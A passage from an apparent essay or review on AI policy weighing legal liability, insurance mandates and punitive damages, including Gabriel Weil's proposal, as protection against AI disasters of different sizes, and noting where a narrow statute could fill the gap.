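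Liability works better for smaller disasters. Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion, could probably pay for a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the state laws. Liability protects much less against a disaster that kills millions of people, or against a small developer with few assets. It does almost nothing about a foreign developer that American courts can't reach.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would strengthen liability. As Bullock describes the proposal, companies would have to carry insurance, pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, and sometimes pay punitive damages. Punitive damages could help if courts imposed them after a small accident that might easily have been a huge one, because the company would still have money to pay for the risk it took. But insurers can't cover unlimited losses either, and legislatures would probably have to pass the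 insurance requirement. Disasters too large for any developer to pay for therefore leave the kind of gap that even Dickinson and Frazier would let a narrow statute fill.
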